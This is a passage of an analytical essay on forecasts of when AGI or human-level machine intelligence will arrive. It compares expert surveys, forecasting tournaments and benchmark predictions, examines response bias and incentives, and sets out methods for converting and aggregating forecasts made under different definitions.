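AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from the data and added a few missing predictions, which left only 65. The predictions still cluster, but much more weakly among AI researchers outside the small AGI field, who were almost as likely to give a date more than 75 years away as one within the cluster. The finding that experts resemble non-experts no longer holds, because people outside AI and futurism gave much later dates, although the numbers are small.

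The correction shows only that experts give different dates, not that they are more accurate. The predictions whose dates have passed can be scored, but all of them have failed or are in dispute, whether or not an expert made them.

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw, which AI Impacts explains with an example. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, a third of forecasters said "ten years", a third said "twenty" and a third said "thirty". By the end of 2010, all three of the ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Failed predictions therefore skew short even though forecasters' habits never changed. If the failed predictions in a real database have the same mix of short and long timelines as the whole collection, that suggests recent forecasters behave differently from earlier ones, which is the opposite of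 what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

Their advice to be much less certain about any AI timeline still holds, because it doesn't depend on either comparison. Experts' dates commonly differ by fifty years, so most of those dates must be badly wrong.

### Forecasts of particular tasks

Researchers have a more informative record on narrower questions. In 2016, AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks. For each task, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the year by which their combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines could do it. The table compares six of those forecasts with what happened.

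| Task, as worded in 2016 | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by early 2023 |
| Write clear, efficient Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting a list | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do much of this in 2021 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
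| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but did not work from video |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | A leading research robot managed 30 to 40 garments an hour in 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025; the top student had 90 |

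Researchers' forecasts were about three years too late for essays and code, roughly right for poker, about 25 years too late for the Putnam, and too early for laundry. Respondents had thought the Putnam was far harder than folding shirts, but machines mastered the Putnam first. Six tasks out of 32 are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the forecasts erred in both directions.

Several of these results depend on the wording. Pluribus played separate hands, with every player's chips reset each time, while the World Series is a tournament in which players who run out of chips are eliminated. A strict judge could say that nobody has shown a machine can win it. AlphaStar more clearly failed to meet the 2016 definition because it got information about the game through a special interface, even though it played better than almost everyone. The essay had to pass plagiarism detectors,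 which in 2016 meant software that looked for copied text. A new essay by a language model easily passes those but may fail newer detectors that look for AI writing, and someone judging the forecast today could reasonably be unsure which kind the question meant.

An extra condition can move a forecast by many years. AlphaGo won at Go shortly before the 2016 survey, so AI Impacts asked when a program could beat the best players after practising on only as many games as those players had. Researchers said 2034, eighteen years after the survey.

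Forecasts are also hard to check because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* counts a task as "feasible" if a leading lab could do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one proves little, since well-funded labs may not have tried. For example, a company that spent a billion dollars on laundry in 2021 might have had a fast folding robot by 2022. It is therefore easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early, which makes the experts look more pessimistic about AI progress than they were.

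AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in its later surveys, including any that its team thought machines had already mastered. This keeps the questions comparable, but it also means that some respondents were forecasting things that had arguably already happened. Respondents in the later rounds expected the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople to come later than respondents had in 2016, and expected it to come earlier only for AI researchers. Researchers therefore seem to have decided that their colleagues had been too optimistic about work that involves moving about in the world.

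### The tournament of 2022

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems by setting the question, the test and the date in advance. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

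The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress.

Three of the AI questions were about how high the best model would score on a benchmark: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

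| Outcome by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. The year before, DeepMind's systems came within a point of gold, but people first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get nine hours over two days. A forecaster in 2022 therefore had to guess how much help and time a judge would allow, as well as how good AI would be at mathematics.

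The experts' forecast for QuALITY was hardly a mistake, since events with a 43.5% chance happen often. The serious miss was on the Olympiad. The superforecasters gave that result a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43, which was about a quarter of the probability the experts gave it.

The four misses in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because all four outcomes depended largely on the rapid improvement of language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to miss on all of them, so counting the misses separately would exaggerate how wrong people were. Hadshar also notes that there was little evidence that the superforecasters' skill extended to technical subjects like AI.

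### LEAP's first results

LEAP began in 2025, when forecasters had already seen what language models could do, so its panelists had less excuse for being surprised.

In November and December 2025, experts forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

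The set had only 15 problems, though, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. According to a note below the institute's post, when the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore solved four more problems than the best single earlier model, but only two more than those four models combined. The forecast was too low on either comparison, but the second makes the jump look much less like a sudden change in what AI could do.

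The panel's other early result concerns METR's time horizon, which rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *b* says how steeply its success falls off. The 80% time horizon is the length at which p(t) = 0.8, which works out at h / 4^(1/b). If *b* is 1 and the model succeeds half the time on twelve-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is three hours. That doesn't mean that the model works for three hours.

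When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the longest horizon any model would achieve by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

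That was already above the public's median, and the record had more than seven months to rise the further 10% needed to pass the experts' figure. Even if the horizon took a year to double, it would reach about 4.8 hours by the end of December, so all three medians will probably turn out too low. The forecasts were still reasonable. The panelists expected the horizon to more than double in eight months, and it did so in less than three weeks because METR published the result for one new model.

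### Does this mean that AGI will come sooner than experts say?

Old forecasts look optimistic and new ones pessimistic partly because of which forecasts we can check. As long as most people agree that human-level AI hasn't arrived, a predicted date for it can only be proved wrong by being too early. If researchers expected AI to do a task in 2050, we can only check that forecast by 2026 if AI has done the task early. So failed AGI dates will make forecasters look optimistic, and surprising achievements will make them look pessimistic, even if they are unbiased on average.

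The tournament doesn't have this problem, because the institute scored its questions at dates fixed beforehand, and the benchmark scores could have fallen below the forecasts as easily as above them. The same is true of LEAP. Forecasters in both still tended to predict too little progress. These results are few and closely related, but they are much better evidence of a real bias than a list of tasks that AI mastered early.

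If experts underrate how fast AI improves, their dates for AGI ought to be too late as well. The tournament offers weak evidence for this, because the same people forecast both benchmark results and the arrival of "advanced AI". According to Hadshar, the superforecasters gave even odds of advanced AI by 2060, and the AI experts by 2046. The test for advanced AI was harder than Metaculus's test for weakly general AI and easier than its test for general AI. The superforecasters gave the later date and also missed the benchmarks by more. However, only nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI.

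The main reply is that benchmarks may overstate general ability. Test questions leak into training data, and Sarma and colleagues warn that developers also optimise their models for leading benchmarks. A model can then gain twenty points on a test while becoming only slightly more useful at work. METR's trial is consistent with this, though it tested tools from early 2025. AI tools slowed experienced developers down even though models already did well on programming tests.

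How far the reply weakens the argument depends on how likely the benchmark results would have been if AGI were still far away. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks that a surprise like that of 2025 would have a 60% chance of happening if AGI is that close and a 20% chance if it isn't. After seeing the surprise, her probability should be

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%.

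Now suppose she decides that companies can raise test scores fairly easily, so the surprise had a 40% chance even if AGI is far off. Her probability then rises only to 27%. She should still move towards an earlier date, because high scores remain more likely if AGI is close. But she can't use the number of points by which forecasters missed a benchmark to work out how many years earlier that date should be.

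METR's measure is harder to dismiss than exam scores because its longer tasks look more like real work. But they are still software tasks with checkable results, and rapid progress on code doesn't show that AI is improving as quickly at the hardest jobs. In 2016, researchers were too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about folding laundry, so applying a single correction to all their forecasts would have made some of them worse.

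Experts have also changed their minds since 2022. The AI Impacts date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier over the next two surveys, to 2042. Those respondents had seen ChatGPT and much of the progress that surprised the tournament's forecasters, so moving the date even earlier because of poor forecasts made in 2022 would partly count the same evidence twice. LiveCodeBench Pro and the METR result are newer and give a better reason to adjust. They suggest that experts still somewhat underestimate progress, but they don't show by how much.

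Correcting for earlier forecasting errors has gone wrong before. Some of the tournament's teams defended later dates for advanced AI by citing the poor record of earlier predictions, including Kurzweil's, and what they saw as an optimistic bias on Metaculus. The failures they cited were real, but forecasters who took them as a reason to expect slow progress in general would have done badly on the benchmark forecasts that came due three years later.

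The recent errors justify giving more probability to early dates than the typical expert does, particularly for AI that works mainly with text, mathematics and code. They give much less reason to move dates for AI that can do every job, including physical ones. Forecasts of paid work would be a better test than forecasts of more benchmarks, because a company can train a model to pass an exam, but paying clients will notice errors in their books. Experts could forecast, for example, the share of a firm's routine accounts that an AI system completes without correction.

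## Does it matter which experts are asked?

No group of experts has yet shown that it can predict when AGI will arrive, so a reader can't pick the group with the best record. The choice of group would matter little if they all gave much the same answer. Checking this requires comparing groups that answered the same question, because otherwise any gap between their answers could come from different definitions.

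### Four groups, one definition

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent four groups the same questionnaire, which asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
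| Attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

People at the philosophy conference mostly did no technical work and often doubted claims that progress in AI would be easy. People at the AGI conferences thought the field should return to pursuing general intelligence, and most did technical work. The Greek association accepts only published researchers. The most-cited authors were older than most academics, and many were in the United States.

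Experts' background does not seem to decide the dates they give. The two conference groups have very different backgrounds, but their 50% dates differ by only eight years, and those of all four groups fall within ten years of each other. Experts disagreed much more within each group. The standard deviation of the 50% dates ranged from 110 years among the most-cited authors to 200 among the Greek researchers, although a few extremely late answers probably account for much of that spread.

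The mix of groups still affected the overall median. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, partly because they knew Müller and Bostrom as their hosts. The median for all respondents was 2040, the same as for that group, while the average of the four group medians is 2047. Müller and Bostrom summarize the result as "around 2040-2050", which is fairer than the single year people usually quote.

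The groups agreed much less about how HLMI would be reached and what would follow. The median AGI conference attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI, and the median most-cited author gave 50%. Of the AGI group, 46% thought that whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) might be among the most useful routes to HLMI, but none of the most-cited authors did, so people can evidently arrive at similar dates for very different reasons.

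### Groups that gave different dates

A few years later, Toby Walsh put nearly the same question to a larger sample of experts in AI and robotics for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He suspected that experts who did not focus on AGI would be more cautious. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Both dates are more than twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's overall median and more than ten years later than the median for any of their groups, even though deep learning had made highly publicised advances in the meantime. Walsh seems to have been right, though the two surveys may have differed in other ways.

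*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares Walsh's results with 2057, the median among its machine-learning researchers, and concludes that experts outside machine learning hold similar views. But Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which is much easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition given to the machine-learning researchers. Those researchers therefore gave a slightly earlier date for a much harder event. Either they were more optimistic than Walsh's experts, or neither group paid much attention to the definition.

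Walsh also describes a poll by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. None of them chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, so these answers don't necessarily show more scepticism than those in the other surveys. Someone who expected HLMI in 2050 and superintelligence a decade later would also have chosen "more than 25 years", so only the quarter who said "never" clearly held a different view.

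### Asia and North America

The largest gap between groups comes from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America expected it in 74. Many of the Asian-educated respondents worked elsewhere by the time of the survey. The survey also broke down the dates for full automation of labor by region, so readers can compare the effect of region with the effect of which question was asked.

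| 50% date, in years from 2016 | HLMI | FAOL | Difference between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 30 | 104.2 | About 74 |
| First degree in North America | 74 | 168.6 | About 95 |
| Difference between regions | 44 | 64.4 | |

For both groups, the choice of question changed the forecast date more than region did. The FAOL column is rough, since only 97 people in the whole survey answered that question, and the two questions differ in more than their definitions. Still, a 44-year gap between groups that answered the same question is too big to ignore.

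The regional gap was smaller for particular jobs, at less than half a year for truck drivers, about ten years for surgeons and retail salespeople, and about fifteen for AI researchers. If the two groups had very different views of how fast AI was improving, they would probably have disagreed more about truck drivers. They may have differed mainly in how they read "every task", or in how hard they thought the hardest work was.

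The gap was probably smaller by 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2016 gap was between Asia and North America alone. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart.

Neither seniority nor citations made a clear difference to the HLMI date in either survey. The 2023 subgroups had only 36 to 65 people each, so they could have revealed only a large effect. The result is still surprising, because estimates extrapolated from researchers' own careers gave much longer waits for experienced people than for newcomers. Experienced researchers evidently don't extrapolate this way when asked for a date.

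AI Impacts also looked up whether people worked in industry or academia, but it reported differences in the expected date of HLMI only by region. "Industry" includes a bank's data scientist as well as someone training the largest models, so the lack of a reported difference doesn't show that people at the leading companies agree with professors.

The question usually affects forecasts more than the choice of respondents does. When LEAP's experts and superforecasters were given the same detailed definition, their median forecasts were only three years apart. The clearest exceptions are the 2016 gap between respondents from different regions and the gap between Walsh's experts and Müller and Bostrom's.

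Forecasters may be another exception. 80,000 Hours compares the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s, with Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters who have studied AI much more closely. In 2023 Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance by 2030. 80,000 Hours treats the definitions as the same, although Hadshar describes the tournament's test as easier than the Metaculus test for general AI, which should have made the superforecasters' date earlier. But some of the gap comes from when each group answered, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's own dates had moved considerably earlier since 2022.

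### Who is missing from the surveys?

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio.hu reports that 2,052 people replied, or about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

AI Impacts thinks that the survey underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which build the most capable models, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. Including more of them might barely change the headline. Suppose they made up 5% of a larger sample and gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, while everyone else averaged 50%. The combined figure would be

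0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 50% = 52%.

More importantly, nobody can see what this small group thinks unless AI Impacts samples them separately and publishes their answers separately.

### Did the people who replied differ from those who didn't?

A low response rate does no harm if people reply more or less at random. It does harm if their reasons for replying are connected with their views. Because AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities, the size of the error is easy to state. If a share *r* of those contacted replies, then

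survey result − result for everyone contacted = (1 − r) × (average of repliers − average of non-repliers).

In 2023, when the response rate *r* was 15%, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If non-respondents would have said 40%, the average for everyone would have been 41.5%, so the survey's figure was 8.5 points too high. Doubling the response rate to 30% would have reduced that error only to seven points, so it's more important to know how the two groups differ than to collect somewhat more replies.

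AI Impacts used public information to compare 369 people who replied in 2023 with 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as common among repliers as among non-repliers, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate, and people educated in Asia at 84%.

Comparing groups' forecasts can show how much a known imbalance among respondents matters. People educated in Asia made up about 39% of those who gave usable region information and dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They would have made up about 46% if they had replied at the same rate as everyone else. Because they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, their underrepresentation made the published date too late by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than a year.

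The comparison can't show whether professors who replied hold different views from professors of the same age, region and reputation who didn't. It also can't detect the missing company researchers, because AI Impacts drew both samples from its list of published authors, which excludes anyone who never publishes at those venues.

AI Impacts offers other evidence that opinion had little effect on who took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. About 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages of questions before leaving. Katja Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to reply, but argues that there were few of them, since only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social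 effects of smarter-than-human machines.

That figure allows a rough test of the worst case. Even if a tenth of the 2023 respondents were safety enthusiasts who all thought HLMI was certain by 2047, the other nine-tenths must have given it an average probability of about 44% for the combined forecast to reach 50%. Enthusiasts could therefore have moved the date by some years, but they can't account for the whole forecast.

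Grace's best check is on risk, not timing. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Respondents also reported how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive, so anyone with the released data could try the same check on their predicted arrival dates.

### What each group knows

Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of models before anyone else. 80,000 Hours adds that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic. It reports that in January 2025 they were saying AGI would arrive in two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030, and it put their date for a 25% chance at 2026. It also marks their definition of AGI as unclear, which makes the forecast hard to score. When the date arrives, a leader can claim success under an easy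 definition or ask for more time under a strict one.

Their staff also see how much work AI already does inside the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a working paper from September 2026, says that research staff at leading companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. It cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Academics can't observe any of this directly and have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

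Academic researchers make up most of the AI Impacts samples (82% of respondents in 2016). They understand the methods, though often only within their own specialty. Recruiting people by publication record selects less strongly for belief in AGI than recruiting people who work on AGI.

AI safety specialists have usually thought about timelines for longer than other researchers. In February 2026, the organisers of an existential risk summit asked attendees by what year there would be a 50% chance of AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, judging each job by the same standard as FAOL. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045.

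The summit's attendees give far earlier dates than the AI Impacts respondents who put full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2098, but the summit's definition leaves out the last tenth of jobs, which could take decades longer to automate than the rest. The attendees also answered more than a year later. One of them estimated that restricting the question to computer jobs, which excludes physical work, would make their date only one to three years earlier.

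The sample was also strongly selected. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of preventing its dangers, and the organisers chose whom to invite. The range of dates may therefore be narrow mainly because the attendees had similar views. It also doesn't measure how certain each of them was. The 48 who answered an optional question gave a median year of 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI, only three years before the median for a 50% chance, but neither question covered how late AGI might plausibly come.

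Economists can judge whether the investment will last and how quickly firms will put a new system to use. They reason from earlier technologies, which protects them from hype but will lead them to predict dates that are too late if AI spreads faster than those technologies did.

Superforecasters are practised at assigning probabilities to events and revising them, but mostly for political and economic events in the near future. Forecasters who study AI in depth, like Samotsvety, know more about it, but they are also more likely to have started out thinking it was important. Because greater knowledge and this selection effect often occur together, nobody can be sure which one explains the earlier dates.

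IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. That is closer to what company leaders say than to LEAP's 2050, but "AGI-like" is so loose that the difference from LEAP may have nothing to do with who was answering.

### What do incentives show?

AI companies gain if investors think AGI is near, and safety organisations may also find it easier to raise money if the danger seems close. Skeptics of short timelines have interests too. A critic whose reputation depends on language models failing may gain attention by predicting long timelines, and an academic working on a rival method has a reason to hope that current methods won't be enough.

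Grace has faced a similar charge over the AI Impacts surveys, whose funders include Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on AI risk. She replies that she has little reason to tilt the results, because money for such surveys has been easy to find and much of it goes to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. Her answer is reasonable, and others can check her work using the published questions and data.

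Most leaders of AI companies probably believe what they say about timelines. Someone who thinks AGI is near is more likely to start or join a company trying to build it, so these leaders would lean towards early dates even if none of them exaggerated.

An incentive makes a statement less informative, but it doesn't make the opposite statement true. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. She believes that a company's chief executive would predict it publicly with a probability of 90% if it really were coming by then, and 80% if it weren't. After hearing the prediction, her probability should be

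(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

A chief executive's prediction that AGI is near should raise a reader's estimate of that chance only slightly, because she expected to hear it whether or not it was true. She would be making a mistake if she lowered her estimate because the chief executive had something to sell. The same reasoning applies to a well-known sceptic who says that AGI is fifty years away. She would learn much more if the chief executive made the company's date ten years later, or if the sceptic gave an earlier date than before.

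## How can forecasts that use different definitions be compared?

An AI company leader's 2030, the 2023 AI Impacts survey's 2047 and the 2050 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are dates for different events, so they don't show who expects the fastest progress. Comparing them takes four steps:

1. Decide which event matters for the decision.
2. Write down the event that each source forecast, with any conditions.
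3. Turn each forecast into a probability by a particular year.
4. Adjust that probability for the difference between the source's event and the one that matters.

### Start with the decision

Suppose a university is deciding whether to build an accounting school that will need students until about 2045. Its managers want to know how likely AI is to be doing half of today's office jobs by then. They have little reason to care when a robot could replace a plumber, or when a laboratory will first have a highly capable system that nobody can afford to run.

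A biosecurity agency would choose a different event. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety measures should respond to what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can matter before it is widely used, while education and labour policy can follow measured economic effects. They add that some dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI under any definition. The agency would then need forecasts of those abilities, which it could not get by converting AGI dates.

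Choosing the event before looking at the dates is safer, because people who see the dates first can be tempted to choose whichever definition gives a convenient one. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the 2023 AI Impacts survey and found seven that reported a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The survey's own abstract puts HLMI first, so this doesn't prove that anyone picked the date they liked. But readers of those six works would not have learned that a very similar question had produced a date 69 years later.

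### Fitting a curve to three answers

Analysts have to fit a curve to survey responses before they can estimate a probability for 2045. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data shows how much that estimate depends on the analyst's choices.

AI Impacts asked some people how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. It fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, so it can match two of the answers exactly but usually not the third. The median answers happen to fit well. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years reaches 10% at about 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 90% at about 53 years.

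The fitted curves match other answers badly. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. AI Impacts had chosen the curves that minimised the squared error in the probabilities. A miss of five percentage points counts equally under that method at 50% and at 99%, although near 99% it means a far larger change in what the person believes.

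Adamczewski tried a measure of error that takes this into account, and then replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. Neither step changed the combined forecast much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Combining the curves

The method of pooling people's curves matters much more. For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities, while Adamczewski takes the median. Among respondents asked for the chance of FAOL within 50 years, the mean of the raw answers was 25% but the median was only 10%, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

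An analyst could also average the years at which people's curves reach a given probability. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that this gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging the probabilities, but always with a narrower range. Suppose one expert is sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, and another is sure it will arrive between 2070 and 2080, with every date in each decade equally likely. Averaging their probabilities gives each decade a 50% chance, while averaging their years gives a forecast that AGI will certainly arrive between 2050 and 2060, which both experts ruled out.

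Averaging years doesn't work for the AI Impacts data because a few people gave enormous numbers. The average wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

The median is convenient because taking the middle probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year for each probability. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had not looked for a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves it under certain conditions. The paper also shows that the median is better calibrated than the average when the experts are independent and well calibrated themselves, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. AI researchers read much of the same work, and nobody has shown that they are well calibrated about AGI, so this is only a weak reason to use the median here.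 Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

Finally, he merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he thought the two questions describe essentially the same achievement. This table shows the years in which the resulting curves reach 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
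| FAOL, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

AI Impacts' own published 50% date for FAOL was 2116, slightly later than the 2110 here.

The headline date could therefore have been 2073 instead of 2047 without any respondent changing an answer. The merged forecast is also narrower, with 55 years between its 20% and 80% dates compared with 79 for HLMI, even though it combines answers that disagree more.

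Merging makes sense for someone who wants one summary of the survey, but less so for the university. If researchers pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation", the merged curve isn't a forecast of either event. Adamczewski points out that AI Impacts already merges answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, although those also differ a lot. That is a fair reply, but both formats use the same definition of HLMI, while the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in more than format. Keeping the HLMI and FAOL forecasts separate is safer when converting to another event.

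A pooled curve can also hide a split among respondents. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%, so the average is far from almost everyone's answer. He recommends publishing the range of answers and at least two points on the curve. In his merged version, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, partly because they had answered different questions.

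### Removing the conditions

LEAP's forecast needs a different conversion, because its 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by the 80% chance of that gives:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the unconditional probability rises in a straight line from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065, it reaches 50% in 2057. That is the date to compare with another survey's unconditional median.

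This calculation is flawed because the median chance of 80% and the median date of 2050 may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving this century. Assuming it does, they give it a 10%, 90% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' unconditional chances of arrival by 2050 are 5%, 72% and 47.5%, so the true median is 47.5%. With other answers, the calculation could overestimate the median instead. The Forecasting Research Institute could remove the error by multiplying each person's two answers together before taking the median.

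HLMI dates are conditional on science continuing without major disruption. If the university thinks there is a 10% chance that a war or a ban will delay HLMI until after 2047, the survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 falls to 45% (0.9 × 50%).

LEAP's experts also forecast a majority verdict on whether AGI exists. A panel that makes mistakes pulls such a forecast towards the middle, as titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong either way, someone who gives an event a 23% chance should give a 28% chance that the panel will announce it. Working backwards from a forecast *v* of the verdict, the chance of the event itself is

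(v − 0.1) / 0.8.

LEAP's 40% by 2050 would become 37.5%, which is hardly worth correcting. Its 20% by 2039 would become 12.5%, a much larger relative change. Nobody knows the panel's real error rate, so the reader can use the middle of the curve uncorrected but has reason to be wary of the early dates.

### When one event requires another

Once the forecasts are probabilities by year, the safest adjustment uses only logic. If event A can't happen without event B, then for any year *t*

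P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t).

An expert who gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do every job by 2045, and a 70% chance that it will be able to do half of all office jobs by then, must put the chance that it will be able to do every *office* job between 30% and 70%. This range is wide, but finding it requires no guess about how AI will develop. The university doesn't need a narrower range if it would build its school whether the chance was 30% or 70%.

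The rule strictly applies only to one person's beliefs, and the HLMI and FAOL answers show that even responses to a single survey can break it. Applying it to two groups is still useful because it shows when they must disagree. HLMI, AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, would meet the main requirements of LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work, requires only 90% of each job's tasks, and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. Yet the AI Impacts respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while LEAP's experts gave their apparently easier event only about a 40% chance by 2050.

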